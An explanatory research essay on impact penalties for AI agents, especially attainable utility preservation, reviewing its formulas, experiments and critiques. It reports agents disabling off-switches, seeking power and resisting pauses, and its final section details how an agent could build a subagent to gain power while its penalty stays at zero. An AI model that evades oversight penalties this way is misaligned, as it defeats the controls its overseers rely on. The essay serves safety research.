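Formula 5 measures the agent's ability to earn the task reward, R, but the agent maximises R minus a penalty. This mismatch might seem to reopen the old loophole, since the agent could perhaps become far better at earning penalised reward while its ability to earn R stayed the same.

Turner's answer is a short proof. The penalty is never negative, so any plan earns at most as much penalised reward as task reward. The best plan for the penalised reward therefore can't earn more than the best plan for the task reward. If we write V*AUP(s) for the most penalised reward the agent could expect from state s, then

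V*AUP(s) ≤ V*(s) for every state s.

So V* is an upper limit on how well the agent can do by its own standard. To keep that performance low, designers only have to limit the agent's ability to earn the task reward, which they know because they wrote it.

The proof is correct, but V*AUP can still rise towards the ceiling. In the workshop with λ at 10, V*AUP is 10 and V* is 18, so the agent could gain 8 without V* changing. Turner mentioned this gap in a footnote and didn't think it was a major problem. It looks more serious given his remark about the box. If a superintelligent AI could attain nearly the maximum even from inside a box, its V* starts close to the maximum, and a ceiling that high rules out very little. The agent would also gain by closing the gap, for instance by building a subagent that makes its later penalties disappear.

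The gap exists because V* is what the agent could attain if it acted without restraint from the next step on. A reader of Turner's earlier work on formula 1 suggested instead measuring what the agent could attain while still subject to the penalty. This measure would compare disabling the off-switch and then pursuing a goal with low impact to waiting and then pursuing it with low impact. Turner said the idea had intrigued him from the beginning and was worth testing, but he worried about how much computation it would add.

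### Doing a task without getting better at it

Shah had a more basic difficulty. He didn't know what it means to optimise for something without becoming more able to optimise for it. Pursuing a goal over time largely consists of doing things now that allow more of it later, and the only exception is collecting reward immediately. The closest meaning he could find was "be greedy", and an AI that followed this rule would be useless.

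Turner replied with an example in which Shah manages a factory. The owner tells him to make a lot of paperclips this month, and threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Turner also compared two ways an agent could make ten paperclips a day. In one, the agent just makes them. In the other, it also takes over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could produce millions a day but never does. The second way obviously gives the agent more power, and Formula 5 captures this difference because acquiring the conglomerate raises V* whether or not the agent ever uses it.

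Shah thought the factory order made sense only because it mentioned capacity and machines, which a manager already understands. Even then, he was unsure whether it would let the manager repair a broken machine, make the staff work longer hours, use propaganda to get other people to hand over their paperclips, or switch to a kind of steel that reduces defects. He also asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner said these were good questions and that he still felt the idea had some merit.

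The formula sometimes gives answers that Turner's manager would not expect. For example, it penalizes the agent for repairing a broken machine, because the machine would still be broken if the agent did nothing.

The penalty also applies to much smaller things. The coffee robot's V* is 0.81 before it picks up the cup and 0.9 afterwards. If it had stood still, V* would have stayed at 0.81, so the gain is 0.09. Idling loses the robot 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. Dividing the gain by this loss gives 1.11, so the penalty for picking up a cup is 1.11λ, the same as for replacing the hand press with a machine that works twice as fast.

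Shah analyzed a predictable world in which reward depends only on the state. Whenever the agent takes the best action and that action is better than idling, the penalty is exactly λ/γ. The numerator is the difference between the agent's prospects after the best action and its prospects after doing nothing. The denominator is what the agent loses by idling, which is γ times that same difference, so the ratio is 1/γ before scaling by λ. Shah wrote that the total penalty along the best plan would be infinite, which is true only if later penalties aren't discounted, but the penalty for each step doesn't depend on discounting those later penalties. It is the same whether the best available plan is to take over the world or to fetch coffee.

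The penalty can also depend on how the designers specify the task. In the workshop, the robot receives its reward as it makes a clip, and formula 5 does not penalize that reward. Suppose the designers instead give the reward one step later, for being in a state where a new clip is lying in the tray. The robot makes the same clips with the same press, but the reward now counts as future reward, so making a clip with the hand press incurs a penalty of about 0.62λ. The distinction between present reward and future ability was supposed to separate receiving reward from gaining power, but here it depends on when the designers give the reward.

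Shah suspected that the unusual denominator caused the problem, so he replaced it with a constant. He assumed that the environment stays the same when the agent does nothing, and that the agent never takes an action worse than doing nothing. Under these assumptions, penalizing each increase in V* amounts to penalizing a high V* at every step. For the workshop robot, a single penalty of 2λ for the faster press has the same discounted total as an extra 0.22λ at every later step. The penalty is therefore proportional to how good the agent's situation is for its task.

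Shah thought this looked more like two older ideas for making agents less extreme, satisficers and quantilizers, than like a way of measuring power. A satisficer stops looking once it finds a plan that is good enough. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of actions instead of always taking the best one. He preferred either of these because they are simpler and easier to understand.

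This seems right about formula 5 as Turner wrote it. Attainable utility can rise because the agent has acquired new means or only because the reward is now closer, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Turner later agreed that Shah and others had given good arguments against the equations, but he still felt there might be a better way to express the idea behind them.

### What random rewards did better

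Krakovna objected to using the agent's own reward at all to measure what people stand to lose. If that reward were a good approximation to what people want, nobody would need an impact measure, so Krakovna found the choice puzzling. Randomly generated rewards at least cover a wide range of outcomes, probably including some that people care about.

The difference is clearest for side effects. Random-reward AUP can penalize a robot for smashing a vase, as long as it counts decreases and some of the random goals depend on the vase. Formula 5 does not penalize a paperclip robot for this, because smashing the vase leaves V* for paperclips unchanged, and the formula ignores decreases anyway. Krakovna concluded that agent-reward AUP cannot prevent side effects even in principle, and considered preventing them essential to a good impact measure.

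*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a theoretical reason for using many goals. It considers an agent that must act before anyone tells it what they want. A restaurant that doesn't know what the next customer will order, for example, should prepare for a range of orders. The paper shows that the agent's best policy trades off the reward it expects, given what it knows so far, against its future ability to achieve a range of plausible objectives. If the agent is equally likely to learn its objective at every step, designers can write this trade-off as an ordinary reward function that depends only on the state.

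This supports random-reward AUP as a way to keep an agent useful until people correct it. It doesn't support penalizing gains in ability, as formula 5 does, because an agent with more ability is better prepared for whatever instructions it receives. Turner considered two different dangers, and a measure that helps against one doesn't necessarily help against the other.

He admitted that agent-reward AUP would do badly in the standard tests for side effects, but he didn't think those tests were relevant to it. In the small test worlds, the agent is the only way for people to affect anything, so preserving its abilities preserves theirs. In the real world, people have abilities of their own, and agent-reward AUP is meant only to remove the agent's reason for taking them away. He also thought a superhuman agent could get around random rewards by holding all the auxiliary values constant while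 it gained power.

Krakovna was not persuaded. Turner had tested the final formula in only one small world, with an off-switch, and only after several patches. Krakovna took the patches as a sign that more problems remained undiscovered and that a simpler formulation probably existed. Turner gave a 65% chance that penalizing a superhuman agent for its own attainable utility works better than penalizing it for other attainable utilities, but allowed that returning to random rewards might help.

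### The planner that is never surprised

Shah's last objection applies to the concept of a gain in power, whichever reward designers use to measure it. Turner's definition of impact depends on expectations, so a traffic jam has no impact on a commuter who expected it and planned for it. An agent that plans perfectly in a world without chance knows from the start everything it will do and what will follow, so its expectations never change. By this definition, the agent never gains power, even while it is taking over the world.

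The workshop robot shows how this happens. Before it swaps presses, its attainable utility is 18, which is the 20 that the faster press will be worth, discounted by one step. The swap therefore carries out a plan whose value was already included in the 18.

Turner added that the definition still fails when outcomes depend on chance. An agent that buys a lottery ticket will be better off than it expected if it wins and worse off if it loses, but the average change is zero for any agent whose expectations are accurate.

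Formula 5 avoids giving zero everywhere because it compares the agent with a version of itself that wastes one step, rather than with its own expectations. Shah described this as measuring the agent against a "dumber" belief about its prospects. He objected that such a measure makes no use of what the agent understands about the world, so how well it works will depend a lot on the environment.

Shah preferred to get around the problem with auxiliary rewards. The paperclip robot isn't trying to deliver tea, so its ability to deliver tea can change as it works. If it acquires a fleet of vehicles for moving paperclips, it also becomes much better at delivering tea, and the increase shows up even if the robot had planned to buy the vehicles from the start. Shah thought this was a good stand-in for power that would fail only in very strange circumstances or when an agent deliberately tried to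 defeat it. A superintelligent agent might do that, but the idea could still be useful for weaker ones. Turner had given up most of this benefit by switching to the agent's own reward.

Turner replied by separating the ordinary idea of power from the formulas. He suggested that when people say someone has gained power, they mean the person now has opportunities that are easy to exploit and that someone of roughly human intelligence would notice. An agent that receives a lot of money has gained power in this sense, even if it knew the money was coming. A penalty on power in this ordinary sense would therefore still apply to a perfect planner.

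Shah answered that if ordinary understanding is allowed, there are plenty of other solutions, such as telling the AI to be nice, to follow norms, or to do what its owner means. Turner thought power was different because it has nothing to do with human values in particular. Shah granted that there is more hope of defining power without mentioning humans than of defining niceness that way. But any such definition would still have to work for the planner that is never surprised.

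After further discussion in private, Turner described his claim as narrow. He held that the concept is correct, but that this is only mild evidence that any particular formula would work for a superintelligent agent. He also came to think that there might be no clean way to write down "don't gain power", because in a sense the agent always had the power and the observers only find out about it. Shah suggested that anyone who wanted to keep looking should study worlds with several agents. No agent in such a world can be larger than its environment, which includes the other agents, so none can predict everything that will happen.

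## What experiments with these penalties have found

Nearly all of Turner's experiments tested random-reward AUP, not agent-reward AUP. Other researchers have since borrowed parts of the idea for language-model agents, but they measure something other than attainable utility.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues ran the first tests in 2019, in gridworlds, which are tiny maps where an agent moves one square at a time or stands still. Each of the five worlds offers a reward of 1 for a simple task and one way to go wrong:

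- In Options, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good.
- In Damage, the shortest route runs into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- In Correction, the level ends after two steps unless the agent disables its off-switch.
- In Offset, the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. It goes wrong if it then puts the vase back.
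- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent goes wrong if it gets in the way.

The researchers deducted 2 points from an agent's score for going wrong, but the agent never saw this deduction. They generated 30 auxiliary rewards, each by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1, and set the penalty weight λ to 0.67.

One AUP agent learned entirely by trial and error and compared each action with a single step of doing nothing. The other agents planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. The main planning agent compared taking an action and then waiting with waiting the whole time. Turner and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time and ran Krakovna's relative reachability for comparison.

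| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, trial and error | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Planning, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Planning, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
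| Planning, penalised only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The failures in Offset come from using a baseline in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as a change at every later step. The agent therefore saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break. The successful version resets the baseline at each step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, so once the vase is safe, leaving it alone adds no penalty.

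In Correction, the agent that is penalised only for losses disables the off-switch, because staying on isn't a loss. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same step-by-step comparison with inaction and also aims to penalise only negative effects. That may be enough to prevent broken vases, but it doesn't obviously protect an off-switch.

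The trial-and-error agent fails Correction because it compares each action with only one step of inaction, after which it could still disable the switch. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch counts as a change of 1 in the paper's calculation, whereas a comparison with being off would give 250.

Turner and colleagues attributed the better results to these design choices, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. So the gridworld results are evidence for comparing step by step and for counting gains as well as losses, but they provide little evidence about whether it is better to measure attainable utility than reachability.

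The penalty's weight, λ, also had to lie within a certain range. In Options, side effects returned when λ was too small. When λ was above 1, the trial-and-error agent never finished a level, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary reward. The penalty for losing that ability is λ, which is then larger than the reward of 1 for finishing.

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to get good behaviour. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, it would have taken a huge number of random rewards before one happened to discourage the relevant side effect. But these worlds are very small. Correction has only about 19 states, and it wasn't clear that a handful of random goals would still be enough in a world with billions.

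### One auxiliary reward in a large world

In 2020 Turner and colleagues tried this in SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, where each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. The SafeLife agent moves around the grid creating and destroying cells, and earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or removing red ones. The researchers also wanted it to leave green patterns alone, but disturbing them doesn't affect the task reward.

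An agent couldn't learn to pursue a reward that assigned a random number to each of billions of states, so the researchers let it act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each observation into one number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward, without choosing what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning to make the number large, then 3.9 million learning the task with a penalty for changing its ability to make the number large.

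The main comparison was with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. A score of zero is perfect, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | higher | 28% |
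| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red patterns | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. A cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, did better on side effects in two of the tasks, where the world hardly changed on its own. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

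The cases where AUP raised the reward are harder to explain. Turner and colleagues suggested that the penalty might happen to guide learning towards the task. An agent that already behaved optimally couldn't gain reward this way, because its reward would already be the highest possible.

They then varied the settings on the first task. The weight rose during training, and its final value made a large difference:

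| Final λ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

At the highest penalty weight, the agent stopped moving. At the default weight of 0.1, it kept 98% of the reward but still caused just over half of the side effects. This was a smaller improvement than in the main comparison, where only 28% of the side effects remained with the same settings on the same task. The two experiments used different sets of levels and averaged the scores differently, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide.

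Adding more auxiliary rewards made the agent perform worse, although it had helped in the gridworlds. With four auxiliary rewards, the agent's reward fell to 9.6 and its side-effect score rose to 3.77, nearly as bad as without a penalty. With eight, it earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised and couldn't explain it.

Most of these agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the best-performing variant matched the unpenalised agent's reward but removed only about a fifth of the side effects.

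The reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, were mostly impressed. One called the work ground-breaking but considered it a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation. Another couldn't tell what a lower side-effect score would mean in a more realistic setting. A third pointed out that real environments may have no obvious "do nothing" action, and that designers may not be able to let an agent act at random for a long time to train its penalty.

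Driving shows the problem with measuring change against doing nothing. If doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, the car would crash, so every moment of staying on the road counts as a large change. Turner mentions this case in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation* and thinks the answer is to choose a more sensible form of inaction.

The same essay expresses optimism that AUP could basically solve the problem of side effects for AI systems less capable than humans. Turner qualified this in 2021, noting that breaking something nearby usually changes a robot's ability to pursue other goals, but an effect on the other side of the world may not change it at all. This matters for software agents, whose main effects are often far away.

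### The off-switch test of agent-reward AUP

A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the agent's own task reward would work as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife. None of the paper's main conditions tested this. The evidence for this version of AUP comes from Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch.

Under formula 1, the original, the trial-and-error agent disables the switch and completes the level whenever the weight λ is 1 or less. Under formula 5, Turner's final version, it does so only when λ is 0.125 or less, so a designer could set λ much lower and still have an agent that accepts shutdown. Formula 5 also doesn't penalize completing the level, whereas formula 1 imposes a penalty of about λ.

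This is an improvement, but Correction is an easy test. The agent can't both accept shutdown and reach the goal, so the best possible result is to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished, which an agent that never moved would also achieve.

It also isn't clear that the formula detected anything special about the switch. Turner noted that the penalty comes from following the best plan before the agent reaches the goal. According to Shah's calculation, each step of such a plan incurs a penalty of about λ, whatever the step does. Even in a world with no off-switch, an agent with eight penalised steps ahead of it would therefore stay put at a λ of 0.13, because the penalties would add up to more than the reward of 1.

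Krakovna considered this far from sufficient as experimental validation, and wanted tests in a variety of environments to show that the agent could do something useful without simply maximising its reward. She proposed a world with three possible outcomes:

1. The agent puts a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world.
2. It puts a strawberry on a plate while taking over the world.
3. It does nothing.

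A successful penalty would produce the first outcome at some weight λ. Krakovna worried that agent-reward AUP would produce only the other two, with the agent taking over when λ was low and doing nothing when it was high. Correction has no equivalent of the first outcome, so it can't show whether a penalty works or fails in this way.

Krakovna also disagreed with Turner's view that SafeLife was irrelevant to agent-reward AUP, arguing that permanently losing all the green patterns would be a catastrophe for somebody who cared only about them, even if the agent hadn't sought power.

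### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The SafeLife results depended heavily on λ, and the original method gives designers no principled way to choose it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent works. They also replaced attainable utility with scores from other models, which they call overseers. Their penalty for action a in state s is

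Δ(s,a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s,a) − qᵢ(s,a₀)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U(s,a) − λΔ(s,a), where U is its own estimate of how good the action is. This has the same form as random-reward AUP, but an overseer can be anything that produces a number. If the overseers are language models asked about honesty or harm, the penalty is no longer value-agnostic.

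After each step, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The designer chooses the acceptable average loss, α, and the size of the adjustments, η. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a step without a violation lowers it by 0.01. Nine steps without a violation cancel out one violation, so λ rises over time if violations happen more than once in ten steps on average.

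Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. But it requires the default to cause no loss, and every other action to differ from the default in at least one overseer's score.

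The extra term shrinks slowly. If λ̄ is 1 and λ starts at 0, then with a 10% target and the same η, the guarantee only limits the average loss to 21% after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the limit is about 10.1%.

One experiment tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as stealing, deception and killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, scored the available actions for the player. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each looking at one concern, such as fairness or keeping promises. The games have no "do nothing" option, so the default was the action with the fewest violations, as counted by further calls to Sonnet. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum.

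Each setting ran ten times for 100 steps in each of two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*.

| Setting | Kendrickstone: violations | Reward | Pendragon: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

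The violation rates stayed much closer to the targets than the guarantee requires. In *Kendrickstone*, the 10% target halved the violations and lowered the reward by 5 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Overman and Bayati suggest that behaving well often leads to reward in this story. In *Pendragon Rising* it didn't, and the same target lowered the reward by about a quarter.

They also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight, in a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal without harming animals. The animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. They chose AUP's auxiliary rewards by hand, one for avoiding harm to each species, so the experiment didn't test random rewards.

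In one winter run, the agent with λ fixed at 0.2 was so cautious that it stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. The agent with an adjustable λ never stood still for more than 12 and visited nearly twice as many squares, but it also did more harm (55 against 19). Over longer runs in which both agents harmed animals on about 22 to 23% of steps, the adjustable agent earned a higher reward than the fixed one (70 against 62).

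This is useful for frequent, minor harm, where a designer can decide how much is acceptable and correct the agent while it runs. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, and a long record of safe steps lowers it. An agent could behave well for a year, then do something irreversible, and still have an excellent average.

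### Taking away tools

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) limits power more directly. Its agents are language models that call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting a model to software and data. The paper defines an agent's power in a given state as the set of actions available to it. An agent that logs in as an administrator gains power because it can then use more tools.

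SafeMCP is a separate program that runs on the server providing the tools, and it subtracts nothing from the agent's reward. It is built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. When the agent requests an action, SafeMCP predicts the state that would follow. If that state is unsafe, it blocks the action. If the state is safe but some tools would lead from there to disaster, it allows the action and hides those tools at the next step.

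In one example, an agent with administrator access plans to switch off a firewall. SafeMCP hides the tool for doing so, and the agent opens the specific ports it needs instead. It keeps some of its new power and loses only the part that SafeMCP classifies as dangerous. Agent-reward AUP would penalize the agent for any gain in power that helped with its task.

The researchers built PowerSeeking Bench, a test of 112 prompts with 80 simulated tools. The instructions tell the agent to put efficiency before safety. The agent then meets an obstacle, such as a refused permission, that gives it a reason to acquire more access. A language model judged whether the agent avoided the dangerous action (safety) and whether it took an acceptable course of action (utility).

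| Agent | Safety without SafeMCP | Safety with it | Utility without SafeMCP | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Agents with fewer tools did better on utility, probably in part because an agent could score well without finishing the original job. An acceptable course could include reporting the obstacle or asking a person for authorisation. Qwen3Guard, a conventional safety filter, achieved perfect safety with all three agents, but their utility fell to between 0 and 0.07.

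On ToolEmu, an older test of accidental harm, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its utility from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and utility fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

These results suggest that designers can limit an agent's power without making it useless, at least when they can specify which states are unsafe and train a program to predict them. Turner had hoped that designers would not need to supply that knowledge. By 2026, newer models had also long surpassed the ones tested. Wang and colleagues left GPT-4o out of their power-seeking test because it often behaved too well to show the problem.

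### Tests that are still missing

Nobody seems to have published a result for Krakovna's strawberry test. Turner was curious about such experiments and suggested that a gridworld for power-seeking would make a good project for a newcomer to the field. He would have built one himself, but he was working by dictation at the time and found it hard to code that way.

Researchers now study power-seeking in current systems. *SysAdmin* (2026), for example, is about measuring how far frontier models seek power as a means to other ends. But such measurements don't show that a penalty removes this tendency while leaving the agent able to work.

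There is also no direct evidence that keeping an agent's power low protects anyone else's. In the gridworlds and SafeLife, nobody else has goals that the agent could frustrate. MACHIAVELLI has other characters, but the overseers judge how the agent treats them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the agent's power.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) avoids relying on that connection by rewarding an agent for increasing human power. Its results suggest that such an agent might sometimes refuse to let people pause it and might manipulate their beliefs. The paper calls for tests in large environments with real people, which would be just as valuable for a power penalty.

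The largest gap is that the experiments did not test superhuman agents. Turner designed agent-reward AUP for a superhuman planner that would search for any weakness in the formula. The planners in his gridworlds looked nine steps ahead, and the agents in SafeLife learned by trial and error. None of them could have built a subagent to get around the penalty, and their environments contained nothing to build one with.

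## How a capable agent could make the penalty vanish

Every version of AUP measures power by comparing what the agent could attain after its action with what it could attain otherwise. The designers must define "otherwise", and each definition they have tried gives the agent a reason to behave strangely. The most serious weakness lets an agent build a subagent that gains power on its behalf while the penalty stays at zero.

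### What to compare the agent with

Most proposals use one of three baselines:

- **The starting state** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start** is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **One-step inaction** is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, after everything it has already done.

If the penalty measures change from the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt. Comparing against a world where the agent never acted removes that reason, but gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Filan's example on AXRP is an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as the cancer would have killed. Those people are dead in the comparison world, so keeping them alive counts as an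 impact. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

One-step inaction avoids this. Once the patients are cured, they will stay alive if the agent does nothing, so killing them counts as a change. Turner also liked that this baseline accounts for people's reactions. If they respond to something the agent did by trying to correct it, their response becomes part of what happens by default.

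A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from that point on can miss the effects of what the agent has already done. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent can leave without closing the door and incur no penalty.

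Designers can try to fix this by looking further ahead. In an inaction rollout, they compare what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing for ten minutes with what happens if it just does nothing for ten minutes. They need to look ahead anyway, because a vase dropped from a tower is still intact one step later. With a rollout, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it intends to close the door behind it.

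Suppose the penalty for changing the fate of the vase is 1. The agent incurs this penalty when it opens the door. Leaving the door open adds nothing, but closing it adds another 1, because it changes the vase's fate again and AUP penalises changes in both directions. The total penalty is therefore 1 if the vase breaks and 2 if it survives. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so the total is 1 either way and the agent merely has no reason to close the door.

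*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing online as Vika, 2020) gives a more alarming version. A self-driving car accelerates towards a crossing where the light is red and a pedestrian is in the road. From then on, doing nothing means running the pedestrian over. The car already incurred the penalty for that outcome when it accelerated, and would probably incur another for braking.

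So some offsetting is good. We want the agent to undo the effects of opening the door, which was only a means of getting to the shop, but not the effects of curing cancer, which was the goal. Filan suggested that designers might build in this distinction between means and ends, or one between what people do and what the wind does. Turner thought either could work for practical purposes but expected both to get messy and leave edge cases that an agent could exploit.

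Krakovna proposes going back to inaction from the start, permitting all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. Designers would reward the agent at every step for which a vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off a conveyor belt, so the agent would lose reward by putting it back. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of earning it. Some tasks have no clear point at which they are complete. And an agent that keeps collecting reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still unsolved.

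### Building a helper

With one-step inaction, the penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the two futures in the comparison are then identical. In early 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on low impact, worked out how an agent could take advantage of this.

His first example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, is a robot in a very long corridor. It earns its reward when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Along the wall are teleporters, and any robot that enters one can then go anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. So far the penalty works, because it makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

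Armstrong then leaves some parts next to the robot, which it can use to build a second robot. Building it doesn't bring the first robot any closer to a teleporter, so the first robot incurs no penalty. It then does nothing for the rest of time, which also incurs no penalty. The second robot walks into a teleporter and goes straight to the blue button.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes how the first robot can program the helper so that switching it on doesn't increase the first robot's measured ability. In the simplest case, the helper is programmed to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants. The penalty is calculated as though the first robot were about to take the quickest route to the red button, and a helper that stands still for two turns doesn't change how quickly the first robot would get there. In more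 complicated worlds, the helper can be programmed to assist or obstruct the first robot, if it ever goes for the red button, by exactly the amount that keeps its measured ability constant. The first robot never goes for the button, so the helper never has to do this.

The obvious remedy is to count the helper's abilities too, but the designers would then have to define a subagent. Armstrong doubts that such a definition exists. The first robot could get the same result by setting a boulder rolling in the right direction. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the red button, just as a helper's program keeps it from doing so. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent could also persuade a person to do the work instead of building anything.

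In a comment on Armstrong's essay, the researcher Koen Holtman considered a different fix, which was to remove the comparison with doing nothing so that the penalty depends only on what the agent could attain after acting. Holtman rejected it because the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the goal in question. On this view, the loophole exists because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents.

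### Which penalties a helper defeats

The helper has less freedom if the designers measure the penalty against inaction from the start, because doing nothing no longer guarantees a penalty of zero. Armstrong tests this in another gridworld. The first robot begins eight moves from a red button and incurs a penalty whenever it could get there in fewer. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take a winding route that takes 28 turns. A helper can take the short route in 9 turns. Meanwhile, the first robot stays eight moves from the red button and incurs no penalty.

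The helper is worth building if building it takes fewer than 19 turns. If it takes five turns and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, with the helper and 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05, without it.

The helper still can't step on the red button, because the first robot could then collect that button's reward just by waiting. But this is much weaker than a ban on being able to step on it. The first robot also has to give up control of the helper. If it could shout "go south" and the helper would obey, the helper's abilities would count as its own.

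A penalty for losing ability is harder to get around. In one variant, the helper has no legs, so the first robot has to give the helper its own. The first robot can then no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty. More generally, the two robots together can do at least as much as the first robot alone, so keeping the first robot above a minimum level of ability keeps the pair above it too. But keeping the first robot below a maximum does not limit what the pair can do.

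Armstrong's results for the different kinds of penalty are as follows.

| What the penalty is for | One-step inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts about the world | defeated | holds |
| Losing ability, as in relative reachability | defeated | holds |
| Gaining ability, as in a power penalty | defeated | mostly defeated |

This is close to the opposite of what a power penalty needs, because penalties on too much power are the ones that subagents defeat under both baselines. Random-reward AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the agent and its subagent would have to satisfy both conditions. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash but keeping a bank card, so that you have little in your pocket but could get more whenever you liked.

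Relative reachability does better in the table, but Naiff and Goel note that a powerful agent could get around it too. Such an agent has so many options that it can do a lot of damage and still keep every state within reach.

Armstrong's examples are tiny, and with a large set of auxiliary rewards the helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. He expected an intelligent agent to manage it, since he had found ways himself in simple cases. The penalty also only has to be smaller than it would be for other ways of getting the job done, not zero.

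That last point was also his answer to Krakovna, who thought he had overstated the problem. In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna argued that designers could combine one-step inaction with rollouts and choose auxiliary rewards that any active helper would affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed. Armstrong replied that penalizing the agent for building the helper isn't enough if every other useful action incurs a larger penalty. Krakovna agreed that the relative size of the penalties matters, and added a reason why building the helper might incur the smaller one. A car on a winding road can incur a new penalty each time it steers away from a crash, whereas building a helper in effect replaces these repeated comparisons to inaction with a single comparison.

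### The missing turn

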